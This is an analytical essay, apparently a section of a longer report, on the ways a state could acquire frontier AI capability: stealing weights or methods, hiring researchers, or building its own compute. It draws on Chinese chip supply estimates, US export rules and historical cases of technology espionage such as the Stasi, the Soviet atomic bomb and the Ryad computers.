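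Weights can stay on a few well-guarded servers because hardly anyone needs to handle the file. Insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and researchers have to discuss them to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical company where someone answers a colleague's question by pasting a training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. An attacker then needs only one of those employees' passwords to get the recipe. The company's AI coding assistants can cause the same problem if they have read everything and answer anyone who asks.

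The RAND team consulted 20 experts, who repeatedly ranked human spying and careless talk as the top threats. Besides the methods for stealing weights, the study lists several others, including looking over a researcher's shoulder and steering a conversation toward secrets. The experts thought that even an amateur could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or a talkative former employee. Dean suggests that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough, compared with the $10 million budget for an OC4 operation.

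Dean forecasts that in 2026 about 2,000 people at the leading American company will have access to important new secrets, and that 1% of them, or 20 people, will be passing secrets to China. He starts from a rough estimate of how many spies worked on the Manhattan Project, so his figure is a guess about what is plausible. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, went further in 2024 and said he assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of American labs' research and code.

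Companies think some of this information is worth protecting. In November, the AI testing organization METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which the company described as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

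It is unclear whether a company can keep such information from a determined state. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing it up so that few people know a whole recipe. At their highest security level, researchers would work in separate shielded buildings, never from home, and might live on site. Brundage expects that protecting most algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and would concentrate on the weights instead.

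Aschenbrenner is more hopeful that labs can keep their methods secret. He thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, and points out that trading firms keep secrets an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But trading firms mainly worry about competitors, while AI labs also have to worry about foreign intelligence services, which can threaten an employee's relatives.

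### The known thefts

The clearest case of stolen insights is the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages. According to *The New York Times*, OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, the case supports the RAND experts' view that stealing insights doesn't take the resources of a state.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Toner told the Senate that this was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Ding took large amounts of confidential material in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the TPU, Google's AI chip. Prosecutors said he copied text into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was doing this, a Chinese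 startup offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month.

Ding's material would have been more useful for designing AI chips and the systems that connect them than for training a model. Toner noted that even good chip designs are of limited use without a factory that can make the chips. There is no public evidence that a Chinese company used what Ding took to build a better model.

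In the third case, in April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American AI developers. Toner thought that much of it could probably be used to train advanced models. RAND doesn't count raw data as an insight, but a collection of tasks and graded answers can reveal which skills a developer is working on and what it considers a good answer. The stolen data was also twice the size of the weight file in Dean's comparison, so size alone evidently doesn't prevent theft, at least at a supplier with weaker security than a frontier lab.

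None of these cases shows a state obtaining a complete recipe for a frontier model, but copying a paragraph may leave no evidence.

### What a researcher knows that a document doesn't

A state can learn a lot by hiring researchers, without stealing anything. According to Toner, algorithmic secrets often move between companies and countries when researchers change jobs.

A written recipe describes what worked, but the people who developed it also remember what failed and know which problems in a training run will fix themselves and which will ruin it. Suppose a lab is considering ten promising ideas, of which only one works at full scale, and a large test of each costs $5 million. A researcher who has already seen the results can save the lab up to $45 million and months of waiting. This knowledge is especially valuable if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains appear only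 in large models, because the lab then can't use small experiments to find out which ideas are worth the money.

The law treats hiring differently from theft. California refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a researcher can usually leave an AI lab there and join another one, including a Chinese one. Researchers may take their general skills and experience with them, but not documents, and they may not reveal a former employer's trade secrets, even from memory. American law allows up to ten years in prison for stealing trade secrets, and up to fifteen if the theft is meant to benefit a foreign government.

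In practice, the line between a researcher's own judgment and a lab's secrets is hard to police. A researcher who advises a new employer not to bother with some idea may be using ordinary judgment or revealing the result of a secret experiment. A state that hires enough people from one lab could learn much of what the lab knows without any of them copying a file.

Hiring researchers can be very expensive. Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that a Chinese lab could offer someone $100 million. A year later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of that size. Ten such hires would cost $1 billion, as much as an OC5 operation, but the employer would get their future work as well as their knowledge, and nobody would risk being caught.

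Chinese companies have hired senior people from American labs. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, recruited Wu Yonghui from Google in early 2025 to lead basic research in its AI division. Later that year Yao Shunyu, who had worked on AI agents at OpenAI, moved to Tencent, another of China's largest technology companies. Bloomberg reported a pay package of up to 100 million yuan (about $14 million). Tencent dismissed the report as a rumor, but in December 2025 it named Yao its chief AI scientist. Neither company has been shown to have received trade secrets through these hires, and both men had plenty of expertise to offer without them.

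### How much faster a lab gets

New researchers can't make up entirely for a lack of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of progress in software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Research labor includes work done by AI, and research compute is what a lab uses for experiments. If a lab doubled its labor by hiring but got no more chips, it would progress 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. A lab with a quarter of its competitor's research compute would need about 3.1 times as much labor to keep up. The exponents are rough, and the model treats all researchers as alike, so it leaves out the knowledge that makes a recruit from a frontier lab worth $100 million. But it shows why a country short of chips would need to hire many people.

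Recruits also lose the tools they had at their old lab. Anthropic's researchers, for example, can use unreleased models to write code and run experiments. METR attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because the company probably expanded its research compute at the same time. Either way, someone who leaves for a lab with weaker models and fewer chips will probably get less done.

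### Where China's researchers come from

China may not need many recruits from American labs, since DeepSeek produced R1 with a staff trained mostly in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, some of them only briefly. Those with American experience could still have helped, since a few people can teach many others.

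China has also had trouble getting its best emigrants back. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, looked at 100 leading AI researchers from China who were working at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, despite years of tension between the two countries. Many of them could surely have found well-paid work in China.

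American security restrictions could push some researchers to move to China. Brundage writes that frontier companies can't require security clearances for everyone because they depend heavily on people who are not US citizens. RAND's stricter security levels include limits on foreign travel, and a researcher with parents in Shanghai might resign rather than accept them. If that researcher then joined a Chinese lab, the restrictions would have contributed to the kind of leak they were meant to prevent.

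China also restricts travel. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Other reports said some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such rules make it harder for American companies to recruit these people or learn from them. They might also discourage a Chinese researcher in California from going home, for fear of being unable to leave again.

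### What Liang Mong-song did for Samsung and SMIC

The best-known test of how much one recruit can achieve comes from chipmaking. Liang Mong-song was a senior researcher at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, until he left in 2009. He taught in South Korea and then joined Samsung in 2011. TSMC sued him, and Taiwan's courts eventually barred him from revealing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

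By the time of the final ruling, Samsung had caught up with TSMC. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Samsung began mass-producing 14-nanometer chips around the start of 2015, several months before TSMC mass-produced its comparable 16-nanometer chips. Samsung was already a leading chipmaker when Liang joined, and its modern factories and thousands of engineers gave it nearly everything else it needed.

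In 2017, Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC was having trouble with 28-nanometer chips, which TSMC had introduced in 2011. By the end of 2019, SMIC had begun producing 14-nanometer chips. In a December 2020 resignation letter, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometers in three years, a job he said would normally take a decade or more. He ended up staying. In 2022, outside analysts found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in a product on sale.

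Despite this remarkable progress, SMIC was still about four years behind TSMC at 14 nanometers and probably three or four years behind at 7. American pressure and export controls had kept it from buying the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Liang's experience could only partly make up for that. We also can't know how far SMIC would have gotten without him. He was describing his own achievements during a dispute with the company's board, and the Chinese government was spending heavily on chipmaking throughout.

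AI researchers should be able to pass on their knowledge faster than Liang could, since trying out a new training method doesn't require rebuilding a factory. But they still need chips and colleagues. A large Chinese AI company can offer both, as Samsung did for Liang. A wealthy government with no experienced AI developers could match the salary, but its new chief scientist would have to spend the first years hiring the rest of the team.

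## Can a state catch up with its own computing power?

A state can also train a frontier model itself, which takes data, good methods, experienced researchers and a large number of chips. For China and other countries under US export controls, chips are the hardest to get, however much they are willing to pay.

### What one training run takes

A run of 10²⁶ operations is probably enough for a frontier model if the developer has the best methods, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less. Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. In practice, chips lose more than half of that speed waiting for data from memory or from each other. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,000 H100s in 2024, it got about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second from each. At that rate, the run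 takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

Nvidia's newer B300 does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so 11,600 B300s would be enough. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in late November. At that price, renting the chips for the run would cost $200 million. Buying them at $50,000 each would cost $580 million, but the state could keep using them for years.

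A less experienced developer would need more chips. Meta's run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because hardware failed. A state that got half of Meta's speed from each chip would need 58,000 H100s, or three times as many if its methods were also a year out of date.

### What DeepSeek really spent

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the best-known cost figure for a training run, and people often take it as proof that frontier models are cheap. The figure comes from the company's technical report on V3, the model it later used to make R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The run took 2.79 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each.

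It was a small run. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a thirtieth of 10²⁶. Thirty such runs would cost about $170 million, close to the rental figure above. So DeepSeek's computing wasn't unusually cheap. The company simply used much less of it than people expected such a good model to need.

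The $5.6 million covers only that final run. In January 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's hardware cost well over $500 million. That is about 90 times as much, although the same hardware also trained other models and served customers.

American labs also spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. Serving customers took $2 billion, and the final training runs of released models took less than half of the remaining $5 billion.

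If a final run takes between a tenth and a quarter of a lab's research computing, a state that wants one new frontier model a year needs the equivalent of 32,000 to 79,000 H100s running all year. Giving the finished model to 100,000 AI workers takes another 16,000 B300s, equivalent to about 40,000 H100s. The total is equivalent to 72,000 to 119,000 H100s. Buying that much computing power as B300s would cost $1.4 billion to $2.4 billion. That is more than the budget of the largest espionage operations on RAND's scale, but many governments could afford it if they could find a seller.

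### How many chips China has

China has far more computing power than that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source it could find and measures the total in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
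| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The total is about 2.8 million. A colleague who instead worked from the needs of Chinese models reached nearly the same figure. A run of 10²⁶ operations would use only 1% of that total.

China's AI companies have to share the country's AI chips with each other and with every other business that uses AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents, about as much as all of China had. If the Chinese government merged its companies' chips into one project, it could roughly match a single American lab, but it would have to shut down much of the country's AI industry.

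Many of the chips are also poorly suited to training. About half of the legally imported computing power comes from 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with US rules. An H20 has fast memory but only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, a contemporary chip, so it is good at running models but bad at training them. Nvidia won't repair the smuggled chips.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations allege nearly 300,000, and the estimate adjusts that figure for false allegations and undetected cases. Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded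 only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

### Why memory holds back Chinese chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia produces 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much wider because Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

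The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 use Chinese HBM. Half of them use a slower kind of memory, which works adequately for reading a user's prompt but less well for writing the answer.

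Processors seem to be less of a problem. SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could get millions of them a month from less than half of SMIC's advanced capacity. But SMIC is slower than TSMC and wastes a larger share of its output. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that a Huawei chip takes eight months from the start of production to packaging, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

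Software widens the gap further. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but, according to Epoch AI, couldn't complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia chips.

Legal imports could have filled much of the gap. After the Trump administration reversed its policy in December 2025, the US cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the full 750,000 would have added nearly as much computing power as Huawei will produce all year. But by mid-May, Nvidia had delivered none, because Beijing had told the companies to wait, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. Beijing wants its AI companies to be competitive, but it also wants customers for its own chipmakers, and at least that spring it was willing to slow the AI companies down.

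### The rule on data centers abroad

Chinese companies have been able to use the best American chips more easily by renting them in other countries. According to ChinaTalk, their distance from China makes these chips unsuitable for large training runs. That seems unlikely, since the chips in a training run exchange data mainly with each other, inside one data center.

The US government moved to close this route on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center, anywhere, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide it have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia,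 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For an H100, that is

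1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

so a data center reaches the threshold at about 760 H100s. A run of 10²⁶ operations on that many chips would take more than ten years.

The threshold applies to a single data center or a group of linked ones, so Chinese companies could apparently still rent a few hundred chips in each of many unlinked data centers. That would be enough for running models and for small experiments. The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online stores and social networks, and an inspector may find it hard to tell whether a company's chips are being used for recommendations or to train a language model.

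Even so, Chinese developers expect the rule to hurt. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but people familiar with the company told The Business Times that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. If each major model is three months behind the frontier when it comes out, it would be nine months behind when its successor arrives six months later, or 15 months behind if the successor takes a year. Smaller updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed Kimi K3 by four months, would reduce the difference.

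Other companies are already late. Z.ai had planned to release its roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in November. One person familiar with the plans blamed better American defenses against distillation for part of the delay and said the new rule could push the model into 2027. Tencent also announced a delay to its next model in November, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. An analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed US chip restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). The new rule had been in force for only about a week, so it can't have caused much of this by itself.

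### The forecast that China stays behind

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

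A rough formula shows what such a gap might mean for models. If two developers have equally good methods, and effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with 1/*r* of the leader's compute trails by

12 × log *r* / log *g* months.

| Share of the leader's compute | Lag if effective compute grows 15-fold a year | Lag if it grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 6 months | 9 months |
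| A tenth | 10 months | 15 months |
| A twenty-fifth | 14 months | 22 months |

The fifteenfold rate includes both growth in training compute and improvements in methods, while the sixfold rate includes only improvements in methods. If China's labs eventually had to rely on Huawei while Huawei still made a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, the lag could grow to more than a year. Distillation and better methods would shorten it.

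This forecast assumes that American export controls stay strict until 2030, but Washington has changed its policy on chip sales several times. China's chipmakers fall behind because they can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and Huawei can't make enough chips because it can't freely buy foreign memory. Nvidia's chips could make up for both problems if Washington allowed their sale. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, studied the possible sale of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's best chip. It estimated that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s, and that state subsidies could easily cover the difference. If the sales went ahead, the American lead in computing power would shrink dramatically.

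### The forecast that the gap closes

The opposing forecast rests on money, electricity and efficiency. The investment is large. CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, is on course to devote 20 times as much factory capacity to HBM at the end of 2028 as at the end of 2025, by estimates that Epoch AI uses. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to meet 86% of the country's demand for AI chips by 2030, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China’s AI Chip Market*. Meeting that much of its own demand would make China much less vulnerable to American decisions, but it could still have far fewer chips than the United States.

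Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case for 2030, in which China's memory factories grow even faster than analysts expect. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at least 13 times its output in 2026. That is still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits to get around its outdated manufacturing process, but its AI chips won't use this technique until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to start using something similar.

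China has an advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and in 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, so it can run large numbers of inefficient chips. But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. If each H100 and its cooling take 1.4 kilowatts, a 100-day run on 29,000 of them uses about 97 gigawatt-hours. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs less than $8 million, compared with $200 million to rent the chips. China's advantage would matter much more if American companies had more chips than they could power.

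Efficiency is the strongest part of the case that a state can catch up with its own computing power. Chinese labs have had to make the most of scarce chips, and they are good at it. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's software could improve quickly because Chinese labs that can't get Nvidia chips will find its faults and help fix them. But American labs also benefit from better methods, including any that Chinese companies publish, so efficiency closes the gap only if Chinese labs improve faster or keep their discoveries to themselves.

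The two forecasts partly answer different questions. If methods improve sixfold a year, a model that takes 29,000 H100s to train today will take about 5,000 next year and 800 the year after. China will almost certainly be able to train models as good as today's best, with its own chips if necessary. Whether it can match the best models of that time depends on how its computing power compares with America's, and on that question the evidence favors the first forecast until at least 2028. The new rule and the shrinking stockpile of foreign memory both make 2027 look difficult for China. Evidence against this view would include Chinese HBM arriving ahead of schedule or a Chinese lab training a leading model entirely on Huawei chips.

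### What only a builder gets

A state that trains its own models can start on a better one as soon as it has the chips, train it from the beginning on secret data, and never reveal that it exists. A state that steals weights has to break in again for each new model, while one that downloads or distills models has to wait for somebody else to release them. Training its own models also lets a state keep a team that learns from every failed run.

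Training models on its own computing power makes a state more independent of foreign decisions about AI models than any other route, but most states that do this still depend on foreign chips. The rule of November 2026 required Brazil and Malaysia to get Washington's permission for purchases that hadn't needed it before. China's own chip industry is less independent than it looks. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

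Depending on a chip supplier is still safer than depending on a model supplier. If the United States stops selling chips to a country, the chips it already has keep working, whereas API access to a model can be cut off overnight. The country would have a few years to find another source before its hardware was badly out of date.

### How many chips the other routes need

Computing power also decides how much a state gets from the cheaper routes. These rough figures count a B300 as 2.5 H100s.

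| Route | What the state uses its own chips for | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| API access | Nothing | 0 |
| Small open model | Running it | 1 |
| Large open or stolen model | Running 500 AI workers | 200 |
| Large open or stolen model | Running 100,000 AI workers | 40,000 |
| Distillation | Training a student on 300 billion tokens | 200 for ten days |
| Stolen methods | Training a new frontier model | 29,000 for 100 days |
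| Building | Experiments, training and running the model | 72,000 to 119,000 |

API access requires the least computing power from the state, because the supplier provides the chips. Among the routes that give the state its own copy of a model, downloading a small open one requires the least.

The distillation figure assumes that the student model uses 37 billion parameters per token, as DeepSeek V3 does, and trains on about as many tokens as Alibaba may have collected from Claude. It excludes the chips needed to train the student before distillation, to put it through reinforcement learning, and to run it afterward. Distillation still saves a good deal of computing. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in an investigation carried by AsiaOne, that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly. The American model solves a hard problem once, on American chips,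 and the Chinese team can train on the answer as often as it likes.

Stolen methods take more chips to use than anything else a state could steal, if it uses them for pre-training. Stolen weights suit a state with few chips much better, because the developer has already done the training. The state would also want to run the weights at home, because the operator of a foreign data center might notice what its customer was running and, under the new rule, may not be able to rent out enough chips anyway.

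China's H20s are very poor for training but would be well suited to running a model, as would a much smaller collection of chips in a country that could never build a frontier model. For example, 200 H100s can run a large model for 500 AI workers, but they would take about 40 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

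## When states copied technology before, did theft replace building?

No one has confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights, so the best evidence about what states do with stolen technology comes from older cases. In the best-documented ones, spies saved their governments time and money, but those governments still had to build whole industries to use what the spies took.

### East Germany's industrial spies

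The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, kept a database of the technical information its informants sent from the West. Each entry recorded the date, the source and a few keywords. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall, and two economists, Glitz and Meyersson, used it to measure what the spying achieved. Their 2017 working paper, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, counts 189,725 entries from nearly 3,000 informants between 1968 and 1989. Of the entries they could match to an industry, about two-thirds concerned computers and electronics.

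They sorted the entries into 16 industries and compared each industry's productivity in the two Germanys. Their measure, total factor productivity, is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. If *W* is an industry's productivity in West Germany and *E* its productivity in East Germany, they estimated, over three-year periods,

change in log(*W*/*E*) = −*a* × (recent intelligence / East German output) + other factors.

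The other factors include patent applications and how far behind the industry already was. The estimated *a* is positive, which means that the gap narrowed after more intelligence came in.

The economists checked whether the Stasi had simply sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway. They repeated the estimate using only the pattern of spying that already existed in 1970, and then using the drop in intelligence when productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the original one. They also found no consistent link between the Stasi's intelligence and productivity growth in 18 other countries that had not received it.

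Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper version puts East German productivity at about 35% of the West German level in 1989, so their estimate implies about 30% without espionage.

East Germany got a good return on a small spying budget. The last head of its foreign intelligence service said operations cost about 17.5 million East German and 13.5 million West German marks a year in the late 1980s. The working paper estimates the benefit in 1988 at 7.3 billion West German marks. The budget figure may leave out a lot, such as salaries, but the estimated benefit would still far exceed a budget many times larger.

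Espionage still didn't let East Germany catch up in the industry it spied on most. West German electronics companies were 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The working paper estimates that the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 without espionage. In November 1986, for example, the head of the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Spies delivered several items in 1988, and the company showed off a working chip that September. By then, Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years.

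Stolen information helped most in the East German industries that were already closest to West German standards. In the quarter of cases where East Germany was furthest behind, the economists found no clear effect, presumably because its engineers couldn't use the information. Most of the benefit came from a small number of very good reports.

East German industries that received more intelligence went on to apply for fewer patents, which suggests that stolen research partly replaced their own. Meyersson told *Science*, in an article excerpted by OODA Loop, that espionage is "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader". According to Gudrais (2008), in *The Seductions of Snooping*, the historian Kristie Macrakis concluded that the Stasi's technology spying was mostly futile as a way of overtaking the West, and that East Germany should have invested in innovation instead.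 The two views are compatible, since Glitz and Meyersson measured whether the gap with the West was smaller than it would have been without the spying, and Macrakis asked whether East Germany could get ahead.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet bomb is the strongest case for theft. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, told Soviet intelligence how to detonate a bomb by implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it explodes. He also supplied a sketch of the bomb showing its components and main dimensions. On August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb built to the American design.

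Carnegie Corporation's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on historian David Holloway's book about the Soviet program, reports that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. Spying therefore saved about two or three years. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists used the stolen information so well because their own nuclear research was already advanced before the war.

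Even with a complete American design, Soviet scientists still had to do most of the research. Lavrentii Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, suspected at first that the intelligence reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money, so scientists had to check everything. *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001) reports that this took a huge amount of theoretical and experimental work, and that most of the people doing it did not learn until the 1990s that they had been following an American design. *The Khariton version*, by Khariton and Smirnov, rejects the claim that spies rather than physicists produced the bomb. Both Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, and the former intelligence officers who claimed the credit had reputations to defend.

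Espionage could not supply the uranium for the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had no uranium industry, and in 1944 and 1945 donkeys and camels were carrying ore out of the Pamir Mountains. The first research reactor needed about 50 tons of pure uranium. Soviet teams met that need with about 100 tons of uranium compounds they found in defeated Germany, but a bomb also required mines, processing plants, larger reactors and factories. In 1950, the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the program. Stalin told its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to ask for whatever he liked, and nearly all of the money and labor went into building the bomb rather than espionage.

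The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, argues that the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet heavy industry slowed the bomb project most. The United States and its partners had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. If Gordin is right, a stolen design could save time only on work that wasn't held up by the uranium shortage, and the estimate of two or three years saved may be too high. But using a design that had already worked spared the project a failed test, which could have used up scarce plutonium and led to the deaths of several scientists.

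Copying also delayed a better Soviet design, because physicists slowed their work on it to build the American one first. When they tested their own version in 1951, it weighed about half as much as the copy and was about twice as powerful.

### Copying IBM's computers

In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Most Soviet computers were incompatible with one another, so users had to write much of their own software. The Soviet Union decided to build a copy, called Ryad, and got five Eastern European allies to help. The decision officially dates from December 1969, but a senior Soviet scientist had leaked it at least five years earlier, according to Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*.

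The plan made sense because a proven design would let Soviet engineers skip years of development and use IBM's large library of existing software. They probably also had System/360 machines and documents that Soviet agents had obtained despite a Western embargo. But the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) points out that having a machine to inspect doesn't reduce the work of moving from a laboratory prototype to mass production. When planning began, Soviet factories were not yet mass-producing integrated circuits, the basic components of the new machines.

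By 1973, the Ryad program was at least three years late. Moscow had apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred. One medium-sized model cost about $1.2 million at the official exchange rate, five times as much as the IBM machine it resembled.

IBM, meanwhile, had announced a newer line, the System/370, in 1970, and a later CIA report describes Ryad models patterned on that as well. The bloc eventually installed more than 15,000 Ryads, according to *RYAD*, a post on a technology forum, but few were fully compatible with IBM's products, and they were years late with features such as virtual memory. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey in a computing journal, called the Ryads backward by Western and Japanese standards but still important to the bloc's economy.

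It's hard to say whether original Soviet designs would have done better, since a shortage of good components would have held them back too. Copying did make the Soviet Union dependent on IBM's decisions, because Soviet engineers had to reproduce each new IBM feature. It also displaced some of the allies' own computers. Poland, for example, was already building machines based on British technology when Moscow pressed it to put Ryad, the line of IBM copies, first.

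### Why stealth fighters are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that stealing weapons technology now helps much less than it used to. They compare two attempts at imitation a century apart. Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a revolutionary battleship, in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service within three years. China, by contrast, has struggled to match American stealth fighters despite modern communications, global trade and cyber-espionage.

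They blame complexity, because a modern fighter combines hundreds of thousands of parts with millions of lines of software, and a small change in one part can cause trouble in another. A country needs an advanced industrial and scientific base before it can use stolen designs. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that engineers have it from experience and never wrote it down. In War on the Rocks, the two cite former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that knowledge of this kind can hardly be stolen.

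The F-35 is a good test of whether theft replaces building. In 2009, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers had copied several terabytes of data about the fighter's design and electronics. In 2015, *Der Spiegel* published documents from Edward Snowden's leak that listed radar designs and engine diagrams among the data China had taken. China's J-35, which looks a lot like the F-35, first flew as a prototype in 2012. But China didn't show the air force version publicly until November 2024, nine years after the F-35 entered service. China's larger stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, more than 11 years after the American F-22, and the early ones flew with Russian engines.

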